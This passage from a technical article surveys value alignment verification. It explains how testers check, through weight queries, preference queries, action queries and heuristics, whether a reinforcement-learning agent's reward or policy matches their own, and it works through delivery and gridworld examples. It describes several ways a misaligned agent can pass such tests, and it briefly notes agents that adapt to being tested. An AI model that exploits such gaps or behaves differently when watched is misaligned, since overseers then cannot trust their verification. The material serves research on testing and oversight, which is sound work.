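Two questions are enough to test the delivery agent. Would it rather spend 5 dry minutes, or 2 minutes with a puddle? Would it rather spend 9 dry minutes, or 2 minutes with a puddle? An aligned agent chooses the dry trip the first time and the puddle the second. The agent with weights (−1, −7.5) chooses the dry trip both times and fails. The agent must be able to answer "no preference", because otherwise one with zero weights could pass both questions a quarter of the time by guessing.

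Brown and colleagues show a test like this on an island gridworld whose cells are green (the goal), white (land) or blue (water). The tester wants the agent to reach the goal, mildly dislikes time spent on land and strongly dislikes water. Two preference queries are enough to verify that the agent is aligned. One checks that the agent would rather go to the goal than visit more white cells, and the other that it would rather cross white cells than blue ones. The tester can't work out the agent's three weights from these answers, because many different weight vectors would give the same two answers. But alignment on this island requires only the two inequalities that the queries check, so verifying it takes less information than learning the weights.

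Such questions are harder to write when chance plays a part. Suppose the short route at A has its puddle only half the time. Its average counts are now (2, 0.5), so the tester values it at −4.5 and prefers it to the dry route's −5. The agent will agree if it thinks a puddle is less bad than 6 minutes. But comparing one short delivery with one dry delivery can't test for that threshold. If the short delivery had no puddle, anyone who dislikes wasted time would prefer it. If it had one, the answer depends on whether a puddle is worse than 3 minutes. The tester has to describe the two routes as gambles, or find another pair of trajectories whose difference matches the row.

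The number of questions also depends on how many rows remain. With two features, at most two questions are needed. With more features, the number can exceed the number of features, k, even though k reward samples would have been enough. A preference answer gives less information than a numerical reward, but many systems can rank two outcomes without being able to state a reward for either, so whether the extra questions are worth asking depends on the agent.

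### Does a logarithmic number of comparisons suffice?

Brown and colleagues describe the number of preference queries as logarithmic. The claim rests on a theorem in the appendix of *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), which is about learning a reward function from ranked trajectories. It starts from a large finite collection of candidate weight vectors, of which J₀ are wrong. A random pair of trajectories, correctly ranked, eliminates every candidate that would have ranked the pair the other way. Each comparison splits the space of weights in half, so the proof has it remove about half of the wrong candidates that are still there. After k comparisons (k here counts comparisons, not features) about J₀/2ᵏ remain, and getting down to J wrong candidates takes

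k = log₂(J₀/J)

comparisons. To eliminate 99% of the wrong candidates takes log₂ 100 = 6.6, so seven comparisons, whatever the number of features.

The halving is exact only for the first comparison and is assumed for later ones. The proof assumes that the region of correct weights is tiny and that the wrong candidates are spread evenly, so each comparison is about equally likely to eliminate any of them. In practice, some wrong weights are much harder to eliminate than others.

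In the delivery example, trips differ only in minutes and puddles and come in four kinds, (2, 1), (5, 0), (9, 0) and (10, 0), so there are six possible comparisons. An agent with weights (1, 5), which favor long, wet trips, gets all six wrong. The agent with weights (−1, −7.5) gets only one wrong, the comparison between (2, 1) and (9, 0). If the tester draws seven comparisons at random, each has a 1 in 6 chance of catching this agent, and the chance that all seven miss it is (5/6)⁷, or 28%. A tester who chose the two comparisons at the edges of the polytope would catch it every time.

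The theorem therefore supports the approximate claim that a few random comparisons remove most of the wrong reward functions. An exact test must remove all of them, so its comparisons have to enclose a region that lies entirely inside the aligned reward set.

Even if the wrong weights left over are close to right, the loss isn't guaranteed to be small. An agent with a puddle weight of −7.01 is only 0.01 outside the polytope, but it still goes dry at B every time. The tester's loss is 2, the same as with an agent at −7.5.

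An experiment by Brown and Niekum illustrates the difference, although it concerns teaching rather than testing. They compared two algorithms on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. Each algorithm chooses examples of good actions from which a learner then infers the reward. The earlier algorithm, by Cakmak and Lopes, picks examples that shrink the volume of the remaining region of weights. Brown and Niekum's own algorithm picks examples until the examples account for every inequality that bounds the region.

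| | Examples chosen | States where the learner acts wrongly | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the volume (10 million sample points) | 8.45 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Cover every inequality | 17.16 | 0.67% | 0.97 |

The volume method stopped with about half as many examples, and the learner went on to make mistakes in almost a fifth of the states. Part of this was due to practical problems with the method. Volumes are hard to estimate in eight dimensions, and the method also fails when a state has two equally good actions. If the examples include both, the inequalities force the weights onto a flat surface, which has no volume, so the algorithm stops even if there is more to learn. Brown and Niekum's more general objection would hold even without these problems. A small remaining volume doesn't ensure a small loss, and nobody knows in advance what volume would be small enough.

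Some methods for learning rewards from people also work by cutting up a region. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), the learner starts with a set of possible reward parameters, samples from it to generate trajectories, and has a person compare them in batches. Each batch can cut away part of the set and never enlarges it. The learner has to search the set for the person's reward function, whereas a tester who can write down their own reward function already knows where the boundary is and can limit their questions to it.

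When each example gives several inequalities, one must also choose which examples to use. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) studies a learner that copies actions with a linear rule. If there are A actions, showing the learner the right one in a single state gives A − 1 inequalities, one for each other action. Finding the smallest sufficient set of states is then a set cover problem, which means picking the fewest sets that together contain every element. The elements here are weight vectors, of which there are infinitely many, but the problem has an equivalent finite version in terms of the features. With preferences there is less to optimise, because each answer gives only one inequality. If the tester puts the surviving rows to the agent unchanged, the test has exactly as many questions as rows.

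### When the tester is indifferent

If the tester has one best action in every state, the matrix classifies every reward function correctly. The proof showed that weights inside the polytope are aligned. Conversely, if the tester's policy is the only optimal one under the agent's weights, every other action is worse under those weights, so all the inequalities hold. The test wrongly fails only agents that are indifferent between actions in some state but happen to choose correctly, as an agent with zero weights might.

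When the tester has several equally good actions, the lemma requires each of them to beat every inferior action under the agent's weights, but doesn't compare them with one another. This condition is stricter than alignment. Suppose there are three options, each of which ends the run, with features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The tester's weights are (1, 1, 0), so the first two options are equally good and the third is worse. The agent's weights are (2, −1, 0), so it values the options at 2, −1 and 0 and always takes the first. The tester loses nothing, so the agent is exactly aligned, and its reward function belongs to the aligned reward set. But the agent fails the test, because one row of the matrix requires the second option to beat the third, and the agent values them at −1 and 0.

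So an agent can be aligned without satisfying the lemma's condition, and exact verification allows a test to fail such an agent. This matters more when ties are common, as they are in gridworlds, where going right and then down is often as good as going down and then right.

When one choice leads to another, ties can also cause a false pass, which exact verification doesn't permit, because a misaligned agent can satisfy every row of the matrix. The rows assume that after the first action the agent continues as the tester would. If the tester is indifferent between two continuations, the agent may prefer the one that the tester left out of the calculation.

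For example, suppose that before reaching the fourth crossing, where the dry route takes 7 minutes and the tester values both routes at −7, the agent can leave the parcel in a locker. This takes 6 dry minutes and ends the delivery. Going on to the crossing takes no extra time, and discounting is too slight to matter. The tester prefers the locker, at −6. If they break the tie at the crossing by taking the dry route, the new row is (6, 0) − (7, 0) = (−1, 0), which any agent with a negative weight on minutes satisfies. An agent with weights (−1, −3.5) satisfies this row as well as A and B. But it values the short route at −5.5 and the locker at −6, so it skips the locker and drives through the puddle, which the tester values at 1 less than the locker.

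A tester can prevent this by writing a row for each way of breaking the tie. The short route adds the row (6, 0) − (2, 1) = (4, −1), whose product with this agent's weights is −0.5. But the number of such rows can double with every tied state. If the tester has the agent's full weights, it may be simpler to solve the agent's planning problem and check whether any of its optimal actions is wrong. This removes both kinds of error caused by the tester's ties, but it requires solving one planning problem per agent, which the matrix was meant to avoid.

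### Do the tester and the agent share features?

All four kinds of query depend on the assumption that the agent's reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the tester's. If it isn't, an agent can answer every query truthfully and still pass the test with the wrong values.

Suppose the dry route at C passes a charging station, and the agent gets a bonus of 4 for passing it. The tester doesn't know about the bonus, because the tester's only features are minutes and puddles. The agent's weights on those features are the same as the tester's, (−1, −5), so it passes if the tester asks for them. It also answers the two preference questions, about A and B, correctly. But at C it values the dry route at −10 + 4 = −6 and the short one at −7, so it takes the dry route, and the tester loses 3.

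A question about C would have exposed the agent. The tester left it out because linear programming had shown it to be redundant, but that calculation was valid only for agents whose rewards depend on just minutes and puddles. This assumption shortens the test, but it also means the test can miss mistakes in agents whose rewards depend on something else.

Extra questions give some protection. A tester who has worked out the weights from two reward samples can predict the reward of any other state, then ask for it and compare. At the charging station, the prediction would be −1 and the answer 3, so the tester would know that the features were missing something. The check works only if the tester asks about a state where the prediction is wrong. If one state in a hundred has a charging station, ten extra questions about random states will miss all of them about 90% of the time.

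One reply to the objection is that the assumption is standard. Brown and Niekum also make it, and they point out how common it is in the literature. This shows that researchers find it workable, mostly for learning rewards, where the learner can choose its own features and no other party has to use the same ones.

Another reply is that linearity restricts little when a feature can be any function of the state, such as an activation in the second-last layer of a deep neural network. But this does less to address the worry that the tester and agent must share features. If their features come from different networks, the same weights mean different things in each, so the tester can't check the agent's weights by multiplying them by a matrix built from the tester's features.

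The tester's features may also be slightly incomplete, but the resulting loss is limited and can be bounded with a calculation like one in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Suppose the weighted sum differs from what the tester really wants by at most e in any state. The discounted error over a whole run is then at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which is e/(1 − γ). An agent that is exactly aligned with the weighted sum can lose up to twice that by the tester's real standard, because the sum may overrate the agent's policy and underrate a better one. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the loss is at most 2, so exact alignment with the approximate reward guarantees 2-value alignment with the real one.

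There is no comparable limit for features that only the agent has. A bonus of 2 for the charging station would not have changed the agent's choice at C, because the dry route would still have been worth −8 against −7 for the short one. Any bonus above 3 makes the agent wrongly choose the dry route, and the tester cannot know the size of a bonus they didn't ask about.

The remaining option is to ask the agent only which actions it would take, not what its reward is. Brown and colleagues also develop tests like this, which an agent can take even if it has no features to report. But a short test still has to generalise from the actions it covers to those it doesn't, and the agent at C would pass a test that covered only A and B. An auditor can instead rely on data. In the Seldonian framework, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua discuss alongside value alignment verification, an auditor checks a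 candidate system against stated behavioural constraints, using data that played no part in choosing the system, and gets a statistical guarantee. With enough recorded deliveries through C, an auditor would notice the wasted minutes without knowing about the charging station.

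## Asking only what the agent would do

Many agents have no reward weights to report and cannot rank two trajectories. A neural network that steers a vehicle, for example, takes in a state and returns an action, and the tester may have no other information about it. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) calls testing such an agent black-box policy testing, because the tester can observe only how the agent interacts with its environment. In an action query, the tester names a state and asks what the agent would do there. An action is right if it is optimal under the tester's reward function, and any other action fails the agent.

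An agent's action gives less information than its stated preference between two trajectories. If the agent chooses at random, each answer is only one sample from its policy.

### Why no number of sampled actions is enough

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester cannot verify exact alignment of an arbitrary policy from a finite number of sampled actions. The proof needs at least one state s with an action b that is worse for the tester than the best one. (If there is no such state, every policy is aligned and there is nothing to test.) The argument goes like this:

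1. Take an aligned agent that passes the test with some probability p above zero. If there is no such agent, the test fails everyone and is useless.
2. Build a second agent that behaves like the first, except that in state s it takes action b with a small probability η. This agent is misaligned, because its return from s is below the best possible.
3. Each time the tester asks a question, the second agent answers as the first would with probability at least 1 − η. If the test has n questions, the second agent passes with probability at least p(1 − η)ⁿ.
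4. That number is above zero for every finite n. Exact verification requires it to be zero.

Suppose the delivery agent takes the wrong route at crossing B 1% of the time, and the tester asks about B 100 times. The agent gets every answer right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To bring this probability below 5%, the tester has to ask 299 times. An agent that errs 0.1% of the time would take 2,995 questions. In general, the tester needs about 3/η questions per state, where η is the agent's error rate there, but the tester doesn't know η.

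The proof still holds if we assume that the agent is rational. At B, an agent with weights (−1, −7) values both routes at −9, so any mixture of them is optimal for it, including one that takes the dry route 1% of the time. This agent immediately fails the test on weights, because the row for B is exactly zero.

Tolerating a small loss helps only partly. Each wrong turn at B loses 2, so with ε = 0.1 the agent is aligned if it goes wrong there at most 5% of the time. A tester who asks 59 times and fails the agent for any wrong answer will pass an agent just over the limit less than 5% of the time. But the same test will fail an agent exactly at the limit, which counts as aligned, more than 95% of the time. Allowing a few wrong answers doesn't fix this. The chance of passing changes smoothly with the error rate, so no finite test can reliably pass agents at 5% and fail all agents above it. The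 tester has to leave a gap, for example by requiring correct verdicts only for agents with error rates below 1% or above 5%.

The difficulty disappears if the tester can read the agent's action probabilities. In a problem with finitely many states, Brown and colleagues show, the probabilities at every state are sufficient. For exact alignment, the tester checks that every inferior action has probability zero. For a tolerance ε, the tester computes the agent's return from each state by solving one linear equation per state,

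V^π(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ_a π(a|s) · E[V^π(s′)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and compares the result with V*(s). Many policy networks compute these probabilities before drawing an action, so a developer can often read them even when an outside tester cannot. The method offers no saving in length, however, since the tester needs a list of probabilities for every state.

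A deterministic agent reveals its whole list of actions for a state with one answer, so a tester who knows the agent is deterministic can get an exact verdict by asking about each state once. To ask fewer questions, the tester has to decide which states to leave out.

### Searching for the shortest test

With three crossings, the tester can find the shortest test by hand. Leaving ties aside, shared features allow only six combinations of routes. One is the tester's own (dry, short, short). The other five are misaligned, and each question exposes some of them:

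| Agent's routes at A, B and C | Wrong at A | Wrong at B | Wrong at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| short, short, short | yes | | |
| dry, dry, short | | yes | |
| dry, dry, dry | | yes | yes |
| short, dry, dry | yes | yes | yes |
| short, short, dry | yes | | yes |

Exposing the first agent requires a question about A, and exposing the second requires a question about B. These two questions also expose the other three agents, so they make up the shortest test.

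Brown and colleagues explain why this doesn't scale. The tester would have to list the possible policies, simulate each one to see how much it loses, and then search through sets of states for the smallest one that separates the good policies from the bad. In the six-cell grid, the agent chooses among four actions in each of five cells, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 deterministic policies and 2⁵ = 32 sets of states. An 8-by-8 grid with one exit has about 8.5 × 10³⁷ deterministic policies and 9 × 10¹⁸ sets, and either grid has infinitely many policies if the agent can choose actions at random.

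When the tester allows some loss, it can't judge an agent one state at a time. Suppose every delivery passes two crossings, a wrong turn at either loses 1, and the allowed loss is ε = 1. An agent is then aligned unless it errs at both crossings, so the tester has to ask about both and fail only agents that get both wrong.

Brown and colleagues therefore turn to heuristics, which choose states more quickly but give up the guarantee. They propose three: critical states, set cover optimal teaching, and the states behind the non-redundant inequalities. An exactly aligned agent takes only optimal actions, so it passes all three tests if the tester accepts every optimal action. The errors to worry about are false passes, in which a misaligned agent passes the test.

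### Critical states

The idea behind critical states is to ask where the choice of action matters most. The tester solves their own planning problem, which gives the best achievable action value Q*(s, a) for every state and action. They then compare the best action in each state with the average over all |A| actions, and keep the states where

Q*(s, a*) − (1/|A|) · Σ_b Q*(s, b) > t

for some threshold t. The agent has to choose an optimal action in every state that remains.

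This heuristic requires solving one planning problem and making one pass through the states. It uses no features, so unlike the other two heuristics, it doesn't depend on the agent's reward being linear in features the tester knows.

Choosing t is difficult, as the delivery example shows. With two routes, the gap is half the reward lost by taking the wrong one, so it is 1 at A, 1 at B and 1.5 at C. If t is 1.2, the tester asks only about C, the one crossing the shortest test leaves out. The agent with weights (−1, −7.5) takes the right route at C and passes, but then takes the wrong route at B and loses 2. If t is 0.9, the tester asks about all three crossings and catches this agent, but saves no questions.

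Averaging can also hide a disastrous action. In a state with 100 actions, where 99 are equally good and one is worse by 50, the gap is only 0.5. In a state with two actions, where one is worse by 2, the gap is 1.

Passing the test does limit how much value a deterministic agent can lose. In a state below the threshold, no action is worse than the best by more than |A| · t, because the shortfalls of all the actions add up to |A| times the gap. The discounted loss over a whole run is therefore at most |A| · t/(1 − γ). With four actions and γ = 0.9, this bound is 40t, so a tester who wants ε = 0.1 has to set t to 0.0025. With a threshold that low, the test will include almost every state in which some action is worse than the best.

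The threshold also does not filter out repetition. Brown and colleagues point out that many critical states are redundant because they matter for the same reason as others. If a road runs beside a river for 30 cells, driving into the water is a serious error in every cell, so the tester asks 30 times whether the agent avoids water.

### Set cover optimal teaching

Brown and Niekum's teaching algorithm, set cover optimal teaching, deals with the repetition, because it stops picking examples once they cover every inequality on the weights. To turn it into a test, the tester goes through these steps:

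1. Write down the inequalities that the tester's policy implies, and remove the redundant ones by linear programming.
2. Generate runs of the tester's policy from the possible starting states, and note which inequalities each run implies.
3. Choose the run that covers the most inequalities, then the run that covers the most of those still uncovered, and continue until none is left.
4. Hide the actions in the chosen runs and ask the agent what it would do in each state along them.

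In the six-cell grid, the detour from the top-right corner implies both inequalities that matter. The test therefore has four questions, one for each cell the agent has to leave on its way to the exit.

The tester asks about a whole run because an action that looks right in one state may be the first step of a bad plan. If the agent follows the tester's route to the end, the tester knows what the agent was aiming for when it took the first step.

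The test can still pass misaligned agents, because the inequalities in the algorithm are not strict. For example, an agent with weights of 0 on white and −1 on grey is indifferent to wasted time, so taking the detour is optimal for it and it may answer all four questions correctly. The test includes no question about the grey cell, and from there this agent may go down and around by the bottom row, which the tester values at −5.44, instead of straight left to the exit, which the tester values at −3.9.

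Randomness in the environment can also cause false passes. If actions have random outcomes, a sampled run follows only one possible continuation, and the agent may go wrong in another.

Of the three heuristics, this one takes the most computation, since the tester needs both the linear programs and the simulated runs. Finding the smallest cover would take too long, so the heuristic picks the run that covers the most at each step, which can leave the tester with more runs than necessary.

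### The states behind the inequalities

The remaining heuristic starts from the rows of the matrix Δ that are left after linear programming and bound the aligned reward polytope. The tester finds the state each row came from and asks the agent for one action there. In the delivery example these states are A and B, so the heuristic finds the shortest test.

The matrix has up to |A| − 1 rows per state, or up to 189 rows for an 8-by-8 grid with one exit and four actions. The tester solves about one linear program per row and doesn't need to simulate any runs. The test has no more questions than surviving rows.

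An agent's action doesn't reveal whether the agent satisfies the row, because the row compares two courses of action in which the *tester's* policy takes over after the first step, while the agent chooses its action based on the later steps it would take itself.

For example, suppose the agent comes to crossing A on some deliveries and junction D on others. At D it can take the main road or turn onto a side road that leads to a fork, E. Reaching the fork takes no time, and discounting is too slight to matter.

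| Trip from D | Minutes, puddles | Value to tester (−1, −5) | Value to agent (−1, −9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 8, 2 | −18 | −26 |
| Side road, wet branch at E | 2, 3 | −17 | −29 |
| Side road, dry branch at E | 16, 1 | −21 | −25 |

The tester would take the side road and then the wet branch. The row for D is (2, 3) − (8, 2) = (−6, 1), which requires a puddle to be worth less than 6 minutes. The row for E is (2, 3) − (16, 1) = (−14, 2), which requires a puddle to be worth less than 7 minutes. D and A together imply E, so linear programming removes E and the tester asks only about A and D.

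The agent correctly takes the dry route at A and the side road at D, so it passes the test. It then takes the dry branch at E and loses 4. This happens without any tie or random choice, and the agent has the same features as the tester.

A preference query for the same row would have caught the agent, because the agent ranks 8 minutes with two puddles above 2 minutes with three. Set cover optimal teaching would have caught it too, since the tester's run from D continues to E. The heuristic needs fewer questions because it leaves out the later steps, and the agent's mistake is in one of those steps.

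### The gridworld comparison and its reproduction

In 2021, Brown and colleagues measured how often such failures occur by comparing the heuristics on random gridworlds of different sizes and with different numbers of features. They generated 50 problems for each setting and built agents to test by finding optimal policies for 50 sampled weight vectors.

In the reported experiments, set cover optimal teaching was nearly always right, and asking about the states behind the inequalities also worked well. The critical-state test needed far more questions than either method, and its threshold had to be tuned carefully.

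This fits how the tests are built. A larger grid has more states above any fixed threshold, so the critical-state test grows with it. But the same trade-off may recur in dozens of cells, and removing redundant inequalities merges those cases into one question. Extra features add trade-offs that a tester cannot merge, so the two tests based on inequalities grow mainly with the number of features.

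The results are encouraging for agents of this kind, but the experiment was easy in some respects. Every agent was built to be rational and to share the tester's features. Randomly drawn weights also almost never make an agent exactly indifferent between a right and a wrong action, so false passes like the one at the grey cell would be very rare. Accuracy can also make a poor test look good. If 45 of 50 agents are misaligned, a test that fails every agent is 90% accurate. The rate of false passes among misaligned agents would be more useful to a tester.

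Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, repeated the gridworld work. They rewrote the whole pipeline in Python, with some help from the published code and from Brown and colleagues by email. They spent one month on the exact tests and the heuristics, and a second on extensions that included a larger set of actions. They also tried rewards that are not linear in the features. They conclude that the original claims hold, with high accuracy and low rates of false passes and false fails across settings.

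A reimplementation from scratch is good evidence that the original results did not come from a bug. The larger action set is a fair extension, because each new action adds a row for every state and gives the agent another possible mistake. With eight actions, the 8-by-8 grid would have 441 rows instead of 189.

The non-linear rewards are harder to interpret. If every cell has exactly one colour, any rule that turns colours into rewards is still linear, with each colour's reward as its weight. Squaring the rewards, for instance, only changes the weights. Non-linearity matters only when a cell combines several features, for example if mud and a puddle together are worse than the sum of the two. The tester can then add the combination as a separate feature, but has to know that it matters.

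### Tests of behaviour since then

More recent work on testing trained agents comes mostly from software engineering and doesn't use the language of alignment, though some of it shares the aim of the driver's test. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) wanted a single set of tests that would work for every policy in an environment. They note that most methods search for situations in which one particular policy fails, and that nobody knows whether those situations are useful for testing another.

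Their method selects tests using a group of trained policies. Each candidate test is a starting state from which every policy runs. A test's difficulty is the share of policies that fail it, or zero if they all fail, since the test may then be impossible. To keep the tests varied, the method sorts them by how differently the policies behave and how confident they are, and keeps the hardest in each category.

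Betten and colleagues tried this on four small Atari-style games. A policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps. They compared tests chosen by 15 policies with tests chosen because a single policy failed them, and gave both sets to 20 other strong policies. These are the results when an existing tool, MDPFuzz, supplied the candidates:

| Game | Failure rate on tests from one policy | Increase with 15 policies (points) | Tests from one policy that some policy could pass |
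|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42.1% | about 5 | 74.3% |
| Breakout | 23.5% | about 17 | 62.6% |
| Seaquest | 49.8% | about 10 | 89.0% |
| Space Invaders | 87.7% | about 6 | 38.3% |

The last column points to a danger that the older heuristics avoid, that even a perfect agent could fail. In Space Invaders, no policy passed more than 60% of the tests that came from a single policy, and Betten and colleagues suspect that many such tests are impossible to pass. A question about the optimal action always has a right answer, but the tester has to solve the planning problem first.

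The reusable tests guarantee nothing about the agents that pass. They reveal weaknesses that the 15 policies used to select them happened to have, and an agent can survive ten steps without doing what the tester wants. To make the tests repeatable, Betten and colleagues fix the randomness of the game and have each policy take its most likely action. Under that rule, the agent that goes wrong at B 1% of the time would always answer correctly. The rule makes one question per state enough by replacing the policy that chooses at random with a deterministic one.

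A tester who cannot solve the planning problem at all may still be able to show that an agent falls short. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, do this with a second agent, the challenger. Their system, Delta, first runs the agent through many situations in search of crashes and records everything it does. It then trains the challenger on those records alone, runs both agents from the same starting states, and reports every case in which

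R(challenger) > R(agent) + δ

where R is the total reward of the run and δ is a margin that the tester chooses. Delta assumes that the agent and the environment are both deterministic, so one run is enough to find each return.

The margin δ serves as ε. If the challenger beats the agent by more than δ, the agent falls more than δ short of the best possible return from that state. This holds even if the challenger is not optimal, because the best possible return is at least as high as the challenger's. On five control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated robot walk, Delta found an average of 2,518 such cases per task, and 50.2% more than the baseline methods. These experiments used δ = 0, so the count includes differences too small to matter to a tester.

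He and colleagues also argue that an agent is close to optimal if the challenger fails to beat it, but this inference is much weaker because the challenger learns only from what the agent did. If a delivery agent always takes the dry route from B, its records contain no short trip from B. A challenger that never learns to take the short route will match the agent, and the test will reveal no problem. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that black-box tests in general can establish correct behaviour only on the paths they exercise, and that even this evidence is weaker if the agent adapts to being tested.

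Delta also uses the agent's training reward as its standard. By default, it therefore measures how competently the agent pursues its developers' objective, which may differ from the tester's. He and colleagues say that a user can add new concerns to R and run the comparison again, so a tester could substitute their own reward function. The challenger would then have to learn the tester's objective from an agent that was pursuing a different one.

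If the tester can inspect the network, they can check whole regions of states at once. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the basic form of the problem, in which the tester specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and a solver determines whether any of those inputs produces a forbidden output. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the network must never give "forward" the highest score for any sensor reading within a certain distance of the usual one. There are infinitely many such readings, so no finite list of action queries could cover them.

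This problem is NP-hard for common kinds of network, and the worst-case running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods compute outer bounds on the outputs. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the solver splits the region and tries again, which can also take exponentially many steps. Other methods bound the probability of a forbidden action instead of determining with certainty whether one can occur. All of these methods check a single decision against a rule that the tester supplies. To use them for exact alignment, the tester would first have to divide the states into regions in which the same actions are optimal under their own reward function.

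## When the human cannot write down the reward

Every test so far has relied on a tester who can write down their own reward function. Most people can't do this. A dispatcher may not know how many minutes a dry parcel is worth, but can look at two trips and say which was better. Brown and colleagues write that the case where both the human's and the agent's values are implicit motivates their work, but is hard enough that they postpone many of its questions. For now, they offer a pipeline that turns a person's comparisons into a test.

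### From comparisons to a test

The pipeline works like this:

1. An elicitation algorithm shows the person pairs of trajectories and asks which is better. From the answers it computes a probability distribution over feature weights.
2. The tester deletes duplicate questions. There may be many, because an algorithm that expects people to make mistakes will sometimes ask the same thing again.
3. The tester uses the mean of the distribution, w̄, to estimate how much better the preferred trajectory is, and drops the question if w̄ · (Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂)) < ε.
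4. Linear programming removes the redundant questions, as it did for the rows of the matrix.
5. The tester puts the remaining questions to the agent, which passes if it gives the same answers as the person.

Unlike the exact tests, the pipeline doesn't need a list of every state and action, so it also works where positions and speeds vary continuously.

Suppose the dispatcher's real weights are −1 per minute and −5 per puddle, but nobody knows this. The dispatcher makes four comparisons, which together imply that a puddle is worth between 4 and 7 minutes. If every value in that range is equally likely, the mean is 5.5, and with ε = 2.2 the filter does this:

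| Dispatcher's answer | A puddle is worth | Estimated gap | Real gap | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dry minutes beat 2 minutes with a puddle | more than 3 minutes | 2.5 | 2 | keep |
| 6 dry minutes beat 2 minutes with a puddle | more than 4 minutes | 1.5 | 1 | drop |
| 2 minutes with a puddle beat 9 dry minutes | less than 7 minutes | 1.5 | 2 | drop |
| 2 minutes with a puddle beat 10 dry minutes | less than 8 minutes | 2.5 | 3 | keep |

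The test now passes any agent that values avoiding a puddle at between 3 and 8 minutes. The agent with weights (−1, −7.5) passes, and it should, because it never loses more than 2. An agent that values avoiding a puddle at 2.5 minutes fails, even though it also loses at most 2, by taking the short route at A. The filter kept the question this agent gets wrong because 5.5 slightly overestimates how much the dispatcher minds puddles.

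The order of the steps matters. If the tester removed redundant questions first, the limits of 4 and 7 minutes would make the limits of 3 and 8 redundant. The filter would then drop the two remaining questions, leaving the test empty.

A more cautious filter keeps a question only if its gap is probably at least ε. In this example, that probability is 60% for each of the two remaining questions, so a tester who wanted 90% confidence would need more comparisons from the dispatcher. Brown and colleagues tried both filters, found they gave similar results, and mostly used the simpler one.

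People also make mistakes. If the dispatcher gave the wrong answer about the 6 dry minutes, a test with ε = 0 would require a puddle to be worth less than 4 minutes, and an agent with the dispatcher's own weights would fail. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* studies how a learner can find the reward function when an unknown number of the answers are false. The pipeline has some protection against mistakes. If enough other answers contradict a wrong one, the estimated gap for that question is negative, and the filter drops the question.

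### Why the questions can be too strict

An elicitation algorithm picks questions that reveal a lot about the person's weights. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that these questions may not separate good agents from bad ones, which is what a tester needs. Many of the questions compare two bad trajectories. An aligned agent would never follow either, so it doesn't need to rank them correctly.

For example, suppose the algorithm asks the dispatcher to choose between a dry 20-minute trip and a 4-minute trip with four puddles. The dispatcher values these at −20 and −24 and picks the dry trip. An agent that counts each puddle as 3.5 minutes values the wet trip at −18 and picks it. This agent takes the right route at all three crossings, so it is exactly aligned, but it fails the test.

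The filter doesn't help here, because it measures the gap between the two trajectories and ignores how far both are from the best one available. This question sets the same limit as the one about 6 dry minutes (a puddle is worth more than 4 minutes), but its gap is four times as large. The deduplication step makes things worse because it compares only the direction of each inequality, so it treats the two questions as duplicates and keeps one arbitrarily. The filter then drops the limit only if the question kept is the one with the small gap.

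This problem was severe when Brown and colleagues generated random pairs of trajectories and used the mean weights to choose the better one in each pair. Almost no reward function passed large tests built this way. Brown and colleagues partly defend elicited questions on the grounds that elicitation algorithms are designed to rule out as much of the remaining weight space as possible with each answer, so the questions they choose should be good ones. They suggest that future tests compare a trajectory that is optimal under the estimated reward with a random worse one. This would restore the form of the exact test, which only compares an optimal action with an inferior one.

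### The driving experiment

Brown and colleagues tried the pipeline in a driving simulator where each question shows two possible paths for a car near another car. The "human" in the main experiment was a program with a hidden, randomly drawn weight vector. They built tests from 10, 25, 50 or 100 of its preferences, with values of ε from 0 to 5, and repeated the experiment ten times with new hidden weights.

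To score the tests, the researchers generated 100,000 reward functions scattered around the hidden one. They adjusted the scatter until roughly half counted as aligned, so a test that failed every reward function would be right only about 50% of the time.

The best tests classified every reward function correctly. More preferences always improved accuracy, but only slightly beyond 50. One of the perfect tests had only six questions, selected from 100 elicited preferences. However, these results are for the best of about 2,000 tests, counting every combination of ε, number of preferences and repetition.

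A bigger limitation is how the experiment defined "aligned". Brown and colleagues continued each elicitation until it had produced at least 1,000 questions, and drew the test questions from that list. They counted a reward function as aligned if it agreed with the hidden one on every question in the list that was compatible with ε, rather than computing how much reward each agent would lose. So an aligned agent could fail only if the test included a question left out of the labelling, and a score of 100% means that the answers to a few questions predicted the answers to all the others.

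This finding is useful because it shows that 1,000 questions can be so redundant that they contain little more information than six. But it doesn't show whether the questions were too strict. The experiment counts an agent as misaligned even if it drives perfectly and only misranks two terrible paths, so failing that agent counts as a correct result.

Brown and colleagues also ran a pilot with human preferences, which they provided themselves. Nobody knew the true reward, so to label the agents they generated an optimal trajectory for each reward function and called the function aligned if the driving looked reasonable to them. They describe this procedure as "unjustified", because a car that drives well in the situation they looked at may still drive badly in one that a reasonable driver seldom reaches.

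Accuracy peaked at 72%. It rose at first because a larger ε removed noisy questions that aligned agents were failing. Beyond an ε of about 1, most aligned agents already passed, so removing more questions mainly let misaligned agents pass.

Since Brown and colleagues had again aimed for a balanced set of agents, 72% is clearly better than guessing. It suggests that people's comparisons contain some information about which reward functions lead to driving they find acceptable, but it doesn't estimate how often such a test would be right in practice. Some of the apparent false fails may have been agents that were misaligned in situations nobody looked at. But 72% is also the highest point on a curve, and a tester who had to choose ε in advance might do worse. The people who answered the questions also built the system and judged the results. Brown and colleagues call for a full user study.

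### Asking the agent to explain its reward

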